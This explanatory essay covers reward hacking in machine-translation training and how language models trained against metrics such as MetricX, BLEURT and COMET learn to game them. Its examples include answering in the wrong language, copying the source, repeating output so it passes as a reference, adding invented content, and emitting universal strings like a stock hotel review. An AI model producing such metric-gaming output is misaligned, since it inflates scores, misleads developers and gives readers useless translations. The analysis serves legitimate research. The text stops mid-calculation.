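# Metric gaming and real improvement in machine translation: what an LLM judge can show

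## Translation models, quality scores and training by reward

Machine translation is the use of software, today mostly large language models, to translate text from one language into another. Developers need to know whether each new version of a system translates better than the last. Human evaluation is the most reliable way to find out, but it is slow and expensive, so for everyday work they rely on metrics, which are programs that score translations. Developers also use metrics as the reward in training. The model produces translations, the metric scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring output more likely.

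The two uses can conflict. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual language model, using a method they call WALAR, whose reward is based partly on Google's MetricX metric. The model's average MetricX score on a large multilingual test rose from −7.42 before training to −5.40 afterwards, on a scale where 0 is best. The model may now translate better, but it had been trained to raise a closely related score. Liu and colleagues therefore also had Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose language model, grade the translations and asked human raters to compare them.

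### Scoring a single sentence

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) uses a Czech source sentence as sample input for a newer MetricX: "Připadalo mi, že na mě dýchnul závan z hrobu." The reference, a human translation, is "It was like having felt a draught from a grave." The output under test is "It was like having felt a draft from a grave."

A score for this one output is a segment-level score, where a segment is a sentence or a short paragraph. A system-level score, such as the −7.42 above, is the average over all the segments in a test set. A metric can be much better at comparing systems than at comparing single translations, because many of its errors on individual segments cancel out in the average.

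Lexical metrics compare the output with the reference and ignore the source. BLEU counts shared words and short word sequences, spBLEU does the same with pieces of words, and chrF counts shared character sequences. In the Czech example, nine words out of ten match, and the tenth differs only in spelling. But these metrics can score a wrong translation above a fair one. "I felt as if a breath from the tomb had touched me" is a fair translation that shares only "felt", "a" and "from" with the reference, while the mistranslation "It was like having felt a draught from a garage" matches nine words in ten.

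Neural metrics are trained models that can give credit for a paraphrase. COMET takes the source, the output and the reference, while BLEURT takes only the output and the reference. Quality estimation (QE) metrics such as CometKiwi score the output against the source alone. Some newer metrics work with or without a reference, including MetricX-24, which Liu and colleagues used. They had only monolingual text to train on, with no reference translations, so they had to use the metric's QE mode for the reward. They supplied references for the evaluation.

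### What human raters do

A neural metric predicts human ratings, so its scale and its weaknesses both come from how people rate translations.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is the most detailed protocol in common use. Professional translators mark every error, give it a category such as accuracy or fluency, and grade its severity. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed these weights: 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a segment too garbled to analyse. Their raters marked at most five errors per segment, so scores ran from 0 (perfect) to 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and kept 5 because it gave the best balance between keeping rankings stable and telling systems apart. The weight is therefore a convention and doesn't show that a major error does five times the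 harm of a minor one. In the Czech example, a strict British rater might count "draft" as a minor error and give 1, but most would probably give 0.

Direct assessment (DA) is far cheaper. A rater, often not a professional translator, scores the translation from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, introduced a method of the same name (ESA) that lies between DA and MQM. Raters mark major and minor errors without sorting them into categories, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. No formula links the marks to the score, which helps when one mistake is marked twice. In one of their examples, a German version of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for entering data. The mistake also made the auxiliary verb wrong, so the annotator marked it twice. A sum of error points would have penalized it twice; the annotator gave the translation 70.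 In their test on twelve systems and one human translation, ESA agreed with an earlier set of expert MQM ratings on 94.9% of system pairs, the same rate as a fresh round of MQM.

Pairwise preference is easier for the rater, who sees two translations of the same source and picks the better one. The choice doesn't show whether either translation is good, and a system compared only with strong rivals looks worse than it is unless someone corrects for that statistically. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, keep the side-by-side view but have raters mark errors and give each translation a score. With three translations on the screen, professional translators took 53.7 seconds per segment, against 77.8 with one at a time. The average gap between two raters' scores for the same translation fell from 20 points to 17 out of 100, which is still wide for professionals.

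### From ratings to a neural metric

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has published human ratings of competing systems for years, and these are the main training material for neural metrics. The developer starts from a pretrained multilingual language model, adds an output that produces a single number, and adjusts the whole until the number comes close to the human rating. Tan and Monz (2025), in *ReMedy*, write the usual training loss as

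$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(M(\text{source}, \text{output}, \text{reference}) - h)^2\right]$$

where M is the metric's score and h the human one. They also point out how unsteady h is: even on WMT's high-quality MQM data, agreement between annotators typically comes to a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.45, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained MetricX-24 in two stages, first on DA ratings, which cover nearly 50 language pairs, and then on MQM ratings with a smaller share of DA mixed in. They also added artificial bad translations, because real WMT submissions contain few of them. These were empty strings, random words, or fluent sentences that translate something else, each labelled 25. The MQM training data covered only four language pairs, all between English and German, Russian or Chinese. Liu and colleagues tested their models in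 1,414 language directions, though they applied MetricX only to languages it supports. For many of those languages, the metric's competence must carry over from the underlying model's general multilingual pretraining. That is reasonable to hope for, but it is much weaker support than evidence from raters of those languages.

MetricX-24 uses the MQM scale, from 0 for the best translation to 25 for the worst, and researchers often print its scores with a minus sign so that higher means better. (The 2025 version no longer stops at 25, since long segments can collect more errors.) It is risky to read the step from −7.42 to −5.40 as two fewer minor errors in every segment, because MetricX predicts a rating without counting errors. Liu and colleagues also gave −25 to any output in the wrong language, so the average rises when a model merely starts to write in the right one. Two fewer minor errors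 per segment would be a large improvement. When professionals rated ten sets of English-to-German translations in Freitag and colleagues' study, the best human translator averaged 0.75 and the weakest machine system 2.99.

xCOMET runs from 0 to 1 with 1 the best, and Liu and colleagues print it as 0 to 100. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, designed it to mark error spans as well as to give a score. With a reference at hand, the final figure is a weighted sum: 1/9 for a prediction from the source alone, 1/3 for one from the reference alone, 1/3 for one from both, and 2/9 for a score computed from the marked errors. This last part starts at 25, loses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major and 10 for a critical one, never drops below 0, and ends with a division by 25. A translation with one major and two minor errors gets (25 − 7)/25 = 0.72 on it.

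### Training by reward

In training, the program that supplies the score goes by the name of reward model. Liu and colleagues used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which works on one source sentence at a time. The model translates the sentence several times, with some randomness so that the versions differ; they drew eight. The reward model scores each version. The algorithm then turns the scores r into advantages by subtracting the mean of the group and dividing by its standard deviation:

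$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four translations have the invented MetricX scores −1, −3, −5 and −7. The mean is −4 and the standard deviation is 2.24.

| Translation | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +3 | +1.34 |
| B | −3 | +1 | +0.45 |
| C | −5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| D | −7 | −3 | −1.34 |

The update makes A and B more probable and C and D less probable, weighting A three times as heavily as B. Over many thousands of sentences, the model shifts towards whatever tends to score above the average of its own attempts. The procedure is never given a correct translation.

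If the scores are instead −4.0, −4.1, −4.2 and −4.3, the advantages are exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. A gap of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the metric, now affects training as much as a gap of two points did before. GRPO also always compares single translations, where metrics are weakest. In the 2025 tests by Juraska and colleagues, MetricX-24 without references reached 87.8% on a system-level measure of agreement with English–German expert ratings, and 52.6% on a segment-level one. The two percentages come from different formulas and can only be compared roughly, but GRPO depends on segment-level judgments, where the figure was lower.

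Two terms in the objective restrain the training. Clipping limits a single update: once a translation's probability has moved 20% in the rewarded direction, relative to the model that generated the samples, a further move brings no gain. The other term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model over the whole course of training. For a sampled translation, let ρ be its probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. The penalty is then

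$$\beta\,(\rho - \log \rho - 1)$$

an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, times a weight β. It is zero where the two models agree. If training has made a translation twice as probable, the expression in brackets comes to 0.19; if a hundred times as probable, to 3.6. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so even the hundredfold change costs only 0.036, against advantages of around 1. A larger β would hold the model closer to its starting point. It would not steer it towards better translation, though, since the penalty falls on a real improvement and on a trick alike.

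### Other ways in which a metric shapes output

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways a metric can affect the translation a reader gets. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists data filtering, reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding as procedures that involve COMET scoring.

The developer first filters the training corpus by scoring its sentence pairs and discarding the poor ones. A developer can also train the model on its own translations. For a comparison model, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained on it as if it were a reference. Preference training pairs a high-scoring translation with a low-scoring one of the same source and adjusts the model to favour the high-scoring one.

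Reranking and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding leave the model as it is and act when someone asks for a translation. In reranking, the model generates a number of candidates, a QE metric scores them, and the user gets the top one. MBR decoding needs no reference either, but it can employ a reference-based metric, because every candidate serves in turn as a stand-in reference for the others:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|-1} \sum_{y' \in C,\; y' \neq y} M(x, y, y')$$

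Here x is the source and C is the set of candidates. With 32 candidates, the metric runs 992 times for one sentence. The method chooses the candidate that the metric rates closest to the rest. If most candidates for the Czech sentence mention a draught from a grave and one mentions a funeral, the method correctly rejects the one with the funeral. But when most candidates share a mistake, the chosen one will probably contain it too.

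### Two names for one kind of program

"Metric" and "reward model" describe how a program is used, and the same program can serve as both. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that two research communities have developed these programs largely separately. Both want a score for generated text that agrees with human judgment, and both struggle with models that exploit flaws in the score. Yet fewer than 10% of the papers they cite come from the other field.

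To show the harm done by the separation, Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, on the hard translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. The task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. The benchmark's original evaluation had included no translation metrics. From English into Chinese, CometKiwi was right 86% of the time and the much larger GPT-4o 80%. Into English, CometKiwi did much worse than GPT-4o, scoring 59% against 77% from Chinese and 59% against 71% from German. The original evaluation had therefore missed a strong baseline for some languages, but these results don't show that metrics are better in general.

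Methods can travel in the other direction as well. Tan and Monz trained their translation metric, ReMedy, in the way that developers train reward models, on pairs of translations of which human raters had scored one higher. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r^+ - r^- - m\right)$$

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the metric's scores for the better and the worse translation, m is the difference between their human ratings, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters, so the metric need not reproduce the raters' noisy absolute numbers. Tan and Monz then put ReMedy in the place of xCOMET as the reward for training a translation model and reported consistent gains.

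Gehrmann wants the two fields to share such methods but warns against letting one program replace the other. A score can closely match human ratings on ordinary output but be inaccurate on rare kinds of text, and a model trained to raise that score may learn to produce those kinds of text.

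## What separates a better score from a better translation

A metric's score for a translation depends on how good the translation is and on how far the metric misjudges it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write any measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. For a translation metric that becomes

$$M = Q + e$$

where M is the score, Q is the quality of the translation expressed on the metric's scale, and e is the metric's error, which is positive when the metric is too generous. For MetricX, Q is the MQM rating that careful raters would give. BLEU has no human scale behind it, so Q needs a conversion rate. A change in the score then splits into two parts:

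$$\Delta M = \Delta Q + \Delta e$$

To claim that training made a model translate better is to claim that ΔQ is above zero on text the model has not seen. To claim that it improved by as much as the score suggests is to claim that ΔQ equals ΔM. The MetricX average in Liu and colleagues' experiment rose by 2.02 points, which fixes the sum but neither of its parts. Each of these invented splits would have produced the same published number:

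| Case | ΔQ | Δe | ΔM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine gain | +2.02 | 0 | +2.02 |
| Mixed gain | +1.20 | +0.82 | +2.02 |
| Gain in error only | 0 | +2.02 | +2.02 |
| Loss behind a higher score | −0.50 | +2.52 | +2.02 |

Metric gaming is the part of the gain that comes from Δe when optimisation against the metric has raised it, so it is a matter of degree. In the mixed case, 0.82 points of the gain are gaming, but the model still improved. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines *reward hacking* more strictly, counting a model only if its true reward falls below that of the model it is compared with. Only the last row would meet that definition. This stricter definition suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, but it is too lenient for a researcher reporting the size of an improvement.

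### Why the mixed case is the normal one

Anyone who selects translations by an imperfect score will favour those on which the metric's error happens to be positive. Suppose that a model translates one sentence many times, and that quality and error vary independently and follow normal distributions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove a formula for this situation. If a translation scores s points above average, its expected advantage in quality is

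$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q) + \text{Var}(e)}$$

On average, the fraction of a translation's above-average score that reflects better quality equals the squared correlation between score and quality. With a correlation of 0.5, a translation that scores 2 points above average is on average only 0.5 points better, and the other 1.5 points are error. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.62 points better. This shortfall occurs even when the model isn't exploiting the metric. It is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates this form with a coach who picks basketball players by height alone.

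Under these assumptions, a higher score always means higher expected quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that whether further optimisation can do harm depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks among the top-scoring items, but very slowly. If very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's own), the correlation turns negative at the top, and raising the measure further lowers the goal.

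How strictly developers can select translations by a metric depends heavily on whether its errors are normal or thick-tailed. Suppose a metric correlates with the goal at 0.99, far better than any translation metric manages on single sentences. If its errors are normal, the paper's approximation allows keeping only the best candidate in roughly 50 billion. If they are thick-tailed, the paper warns against keeping less than the top 14%. Under the rule for thick-tailed errors, keeping the best of 32 translations, as developers do in reranking, would require a correlation of about 0.9995.

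Both calculations assume that the error is independent of quality. This is doubtful for translation, because metrics tend to misjudge particular kinds of output. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) treats the problem formally without that assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also drop it for a worst case, in which the most extreme errors fall on the worst items and optimising the metric lowers the true goal's value without limit.

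### Other ways for a score to mislead

A metric can be inaccurate without anyone having optimised against it. BLEU's low mark for "I felt as if a breath from the tomb had touched me" is an error that existed before any training. If it affects the old and new versions of a system equally, it cancels out of ΔM. But if a developer changes the training data and the new model happens to paraphrase more, BLEU may fall even if the translations are no worse, which makes the comparison misleading although nobody has gamed the metric.

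Sampling noise comes from the choice of test sentences and the randomness of the training run. A different set of 500 test sentences would give a different ΔM. A larger test set reduces this variation, but if gaming has inflated the score, it would only measure the inflated score more precisely.

Contamination means that test sentences have leaked into the training data. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), researchers leaked them on purpose. Leaking the source sentences together with their references raised BLEU by up to 30 points for an 8-billion-parameter model, and the inflation was on average 2.5 times as large as for a 1-billion-parameter model. Leaking only the sources or only the references had no consistent effect. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) describes an accidental leak in which 32% of the test sentences had also appeared in training,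 most of them stock medical phrases such as "Werde getrunken" ("be drunk"). In a simulation based on one model's output, BLEU was 40.2 on clean sentences and 46.5 when 32% of the sentences were leaked.

When a system has memorised the reference translations, the metric may still be right. A memorised reference is a good translation, and human raters would also give it high marks, so comparing the metric with human ratings on the same test set would not reveal the problem. Testing the system on new sentences would, because Q really is high on the test sentences but lower everywhere else.

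Overfitting to a domain has the same structure. A model trained on news may translate news better but recipes no better than before, which testing it on recipes would reveal. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance in general. For translation, I would distinguish overfitting from metric error, because human ratings of the same output can reveal a metric's error but not an unrepresentative sample.

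### Overoptimisation

When training pushes a score too far, the score keeps improving while actual quality stalls and eventually gets worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this reward overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured it in language models that follow written instructions. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer that this "gold" model scored higher as the preferred one. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of these labels, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

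They optimised in two ways, by reranking n answers with the proxy (best-of-n) and by reinforcement learning (RL). The gold score R fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the starting model, so it measures how far optimisation has moved the output. R is 0 for the starting model. α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, where α controls the early gain and β controls the loss that eventually exceeds it. This β is not the penalty weight in GRPO. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of answers.

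This example uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n and assumes that the proxy's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. The last column is then the proxy's error.

| Answers generated (n) | d | Proxy score | Gold score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 1.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 | 1.96 |
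| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 | 3.13 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β = 2, where it reaches α²/4β = 1. The proxy column alone doesn't show this peak, because the proxy score is about four times as high at 60,000 answers as at 4, while the gold score is almost the same.

The RL curve falls more gently. It peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72 with a gold score of 1.36, and the score returns to zero at d = 7.39, about 2.7 times the peak distance. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice its peak distance. But Gao and colleagues warn against using d to compare the two methods, because RL moves a model much further for the same gain. They also say the RL formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

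*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then accurately predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped. A penalty for drifting from the starting model acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from that model, although the paper suggests that this result may depend on the training settings.

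They attribute most of the downturn to what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the output outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

These curves may not fully apply to human judgment, because the gold standard was itself a model. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would surely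 prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues say the study's main limitation is the gap between their labels and what people actually want.

Later studies have mostly kept using a model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, as judged by GPT-4's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that the best attainable gold score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that term by only 40%, so extra preference data adds room for optimisation very slowly. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

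Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, optimised summaries to different degrees against one reward model, and their human labellers' preference for the summaries first rose and then fell. This is some evidence that the curve has the same shape with human judges as with artificial ones. But there is no reason to expect the fitted constants to carry over to MetricX and translation.

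### Google's translation system in 2016

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early case in translation of a score rising without any visible gain in quality. Engineers first trained a model to imitate reference translations, then refined it with reinforcement learning, using GLEU as the reward. GLEU, a relative of BLEU for single sentences, counts the sequences of one to four words that the output shares with the reference. It divides that count by the total number of such sequences in each text and takes the smaller result. For English to French, Google then asked raters to score four translations of each source sentence side by side, from 0 to 6. Two came from the neural system, one before the refinement and one after, and each was produced by a combination of eight models.

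| Translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before RL | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after RL | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

The paper says that reinforcement learning "barely improves" the human impression, but its figures show that the human score fell by 0.02 while BLEU rose by 0.81. Google offered three possible explanations: the sample of 500 examples was small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

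From the phrase-based system to the first neural one, BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the human score by 0.59. At that rate, the 0.81-point BLEU gain between the two neural systems should have raised the human score by roughly 0.14. The paper gives no measure of spread for this comparison. If the difference between the two neural systems' scores on a single sentence had a standard deviation of 1 point, the average over 500 sentences would have a standard error of 0.045. A true gain of 0.14 would then very rarely appear as −0.02, though a gain of 0.05 easily could. The sample was therefore probably large enough to rule out the full expected gain, but not a modest one.

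The weak point of the calculation is the conversion rate. It may be lower for systems closer to the human reference. It may also be lower because training raised a score very similar to BLEU, which would be gaming. The figures can't separate these two explanations. Google left reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data because it was unclear whether the method improved the translations or only BLEU.

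In the same paper's English–German results, refinement raised BLEU by about 0.4 on the development set, which the engineers used to decide when to stop, but BLEU fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set. Because the metric was the same on both sets, overfitting or noise explains this better than gaming.

Quality can also rise while a metric falls. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021), training with the neural metric BLEURT as the reward lowered BLEU from 30.21 to 28.94 for German to English, and from 28.81 to 20.75 for Japanese to English. Yet human raters found that the retrained models left out less of the source's meaning. Their judgments of adequacy were mixed, and the evidence is limited because there were only 50 tasks for each pair of models.

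### Whose quality?

The split into Q and e works only if Q is well defined, and in some cases its definition is unclear. Suppose a model renders the Czech sentence about the grave fluently but adds "as if death were near". Some readers will find the extra clause helpful, but MQM counts material without a basis in the source as an accuracy error. By that protocol, quality has fallen and any rise in the score is error. For a publisher who commissioned a free adaptation, quality may have risen. The metric's score is the same in both cases, so the two judgments differ because they define Q differently.

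A model's score can improve just because it stops answering in the wrong language. Liu and colleagues report that the share of output in the right language rose from 83% to nearly 100% for translation into Swahili. This is a real gain, since a reader who needs Swahili has no use for a French answer, but it may reveal little about how well the model translates when it does write in Swahili. If wrong-language output always scores −25 and the rest averages −5 both before and after, moving 10% of all output into the right language would raise the average by 2 points, about as much as the whole published gain. This example illustrates the scoring rule and is not an estimate of what happened. Researchers should therefore report the share of output in the right language separately from the quality of that output.

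The third hard case is a style that raters like but a client forbids. A law firm may insist on fixed terms and formal address, while raters prefer livelier wording. A metric that predicts the raters perfectly would still have a large error by the firm's standard. The developer has picked the wrong Q, but nobody has gamed the metric. Gehrmann makes the general point that judgments of output depend on the application and on the policies that govern it.

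The same thing can happen inside a research project. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the labellers thought the model's summaries were good but the researchers thought them fairly poor. In their own project, they trained the labellers and checked on them throughout. By the end, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The labellers' judgments were then a fair substitute for the researchers' own, though not necessarily for those of other readers.

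So a usable definition has to name its raters. Q is the average rating that a stated group of people would give under a stated protocol, if there were enough of them and they had enough time. A sceptic may object that nobody can observe such an average, and that the split is therefore empty. The objection is right about the metric: M alone is compatible with any Q whatsoever, given a suitable e. But the claim concerns the change in Q, and researchers can estimate a change without knowing either level exactly. Human ratings H contain an error u of their own, so

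$$\Delta H = \Delta Q + \Delta u$$

and ΔH is a good estimate of ΔQ as long as training has not moved u. Random disagreement between raters is harmless here, because it averages out over many segments. A taste that the raters share is more troublesome. If the people whose ratings trained the metric were too forgiving of fluent mistranslations, the metric has probably learned to forgive them as well, and training against it may produce more of them. Raters with the same taste would then approve. To catch this, researchers need ratings from people who check each translation closely against the source, or a different kind of evidence, such as whether someone who reads only the translated instructions can carry them out.

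## How trained models exploit the scores they are trained on

Training a model with a metric as the reward pushes it towards the kinds of output that the metric overrates. Liu and colleagues found several such kinds while training on MetricX, and they give examples with the score that MetricX assigned each one in QE mode. In the table, each sentence is followed by the source language and the language the model should have translated into.

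| Sentence | Wrong language | Paraphrase in the source language | Right language, added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics (English to Chinese) | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.08 | −2.05 |
| Tuberculosis (English to Spanish) | −1.85 (Portuguese) | – | −3.11 |
| Dinosaur feathers (English to Polish) | −3.52 (Slovak) | – | −3.17 |
| Doorbell (English to Chinese) | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| Workers and superiors (French to German) | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 | −0.29 |

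A Korean translation is useless to a client who ordered Chinese, yet its score of −2.36 is roughly the MQM penalty for two minor errors. The examples prove that MetricX penalises these faults far too lightly, but without scores for correct translations of the same sentences, they don't prove that it scores a faulty output above a good one. The training results are better evidence of that. When Liu and colleagues used MetricX as the only reward, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca came to write in the wrong language 92.43% of the time, up from 7.67% before training. This would probably not have happened if correct translations had scored higher.

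### Faults that show without the source

A model can exploit a quality estimation (QE) metric by returning the source sentence untranslated. Liu and colleagues report that a QE model gives such a copy a perfect score. A QE metric estimates how well the output preserves the meaning of the source, and a copy preserves all of it. A paraphrase in the source language can score nearly as well. In the doorbell sentence, the head of the company Ring recalls that he couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. The model was supposed to translate this into Chinese but paraphrased it in English, and the paraphrase scored −0.66.

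Output in a third language exploits the same weakness. MetricX receives the source and the output joined into one text, which doesn't include the language the client wanted. The Korean version of the gymnastics sentence is a reasonable translation for a Korean reader, and xCOMET gave it 97.90 out of 100. Training on human ratings probably did little to make these metrics penalize this fault, because systems entered in translation competitions rarely answer in the wrong language.

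The third fault, repetition, raises scores on hybrid metrics such as MetricX and xCOMET, which can score a translation with or without a reference. When there is a reference, the metric reads it together with the translation, and a close match between the two is strong evidence of a good translation. If a model writes its translation twice, the metric's input changes from (source, output) to (source, output, output). The metric then processes the second copy as a reference that the first copy matches perfectly.

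In Liu and colleagues' example, a Chinese version of the gymnastics sentence is followed by the words "Chinese translation" and then repeated. This output scored −2.91 on MetricX and 89.97 on xCOMET. The Chinese is also inaccurate, since it turns USA Gymnastics into a general sports association and never mentions gymnastics. In a preliminary experiment with only the QE reward, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct produced such repetitions in 100% of cases. The larger Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca did not. Model size may explain the difference, since small models are more prone to repeating themselves and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in a model's samples.

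Anyone who reads the target language spots these three faults immediately, even without knowing the source language. Someone who reads neither language could notice a repeated paragraph or Korean script where Chinese should be, but might well mistake Slovak for Polish.

### Faults that need a bilingual reader

The tuberculosis sentence says that Dr. Tony Moll discovered an extremely drug-resistant form of the disease in the South African region of KwaZulu-Natal. The Spanish output conveys this, then adds a sentence explaining that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and requires special drugs. Someone reading only the Spanish would find nothing wrong. The French sentence about workers ends by saying that they must obey their superiors without question. The German output adds that they may not arbitrarily change the instructions or refuse to carry them out, and MetricX gave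 it a near-perfect score of −0.29.

Translations can also omit content. The Chinese output for the doorbell sentence says that Ring's main business was at first attracting customers with doorbells, that the founder's shop was in the garage, and that the bell hung at the garage entrance. It invents a business and leaves out the point of the story, which is that the founder couldn't hear the bell. MetricX scored it at −3.70. To a Chinese reader without the English, it would look like sensible company history.

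Metrics are weak at detecting omissions and additions, plausibly because this requires matching parts of the source to parts of the output, and they are trained only to predict one number for the whole segment. An ungrammatical phrase or a wrong word often looks odd in the output itself, but a missing clause leaves no trace there, and a well-chosen addition fits its surroundings. Good translations also vary in length, so a longer or shorter text is not suspicious in itself.

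### Universal translations

Trained models can also exploit metrics that use a reference translation. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on six metrics in turn, all of which could compare the output with a reference, and tracked the other scores. They used minimum risk training, which generates 12 candidates for each source sentence and shifts probability towards those that score higher on the metric.

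When a model was trained to translate English to German with BLEURT as the reward, its BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The model had learned to translate very different sentences as the same clumsy hotel review praising the location and helpful staff. It produced that exact text for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a version that differed by one capital letter for another 386, which together make up 36% of the test set. The review's BLEURT score was 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.90 against the single letter "a".

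Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's initial training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suggest that BLEURT's leniency has a related cause, because its developers built its training data partly from translation corpora and artificial variations on them. The collapse occurred for English to German and English to Chinese but not for translation into English. This fits the 2021 experiments described earlier, where training on BLEURT for translation into English caused no such collapse.

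BARTScore rates a text by the probability a text-generating model assigns to it, so predictable text tends to score higher. A German-to-English model trained on it produced long strings of "Mallorca!" for hundreds of sentences. Models trained on another version of the metric learned a universal suffix, a string of words they could attach to a correct translation without lowering its score.

Readers don't need to know a second language to reject the Mallorca strings. One hotel review might pass as a strange but possible translation, but a reader who saw ten outputs in a row would notice the pattern.

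Yan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixes the metric's training signal with ordinary training on reference translations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}}$$

The second term raises the probability of each word of the reference, which a model can't do by writing about hotels. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6. The second remedy combines two metrics into one reward, so that a text must score well on both. Its effect was measured by the entropy of the outputs, which is low when a model keeps repeating itself. The model trained on BLEURT alone reached 6.58 bits. Adding BERTScore or COMET to the reward raised this to 11.55, the same as for the references and the maximum possible for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different. The first remedy requires references, which Liu and colleagues didn't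 have for their training sentences. The second fails where the combined metrics share a weakness.

### How a rare fault spreads

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies rewards that need no reference translation. Its training method, RAFT, samples eight translations of a sentence, picks the one that a quality estimation (QE) metric scores highest, and trains the model on it. In one of the paper's examples, a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky had an error-free English translation that scored 2.84 on COMET-QE, where higher is better. A version that added five invented rules, such as "Never drink alone", scored 5.60. A German version scored 4.58, although the task was to translate into English.

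Such outputs were rare at first, and their number could then surge late in training. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 1% of a model's translations have a fault that the metric always ranks first. The chance that at least one of eight candidates has it is

$$1 - 0.99^8 = 0.077$$

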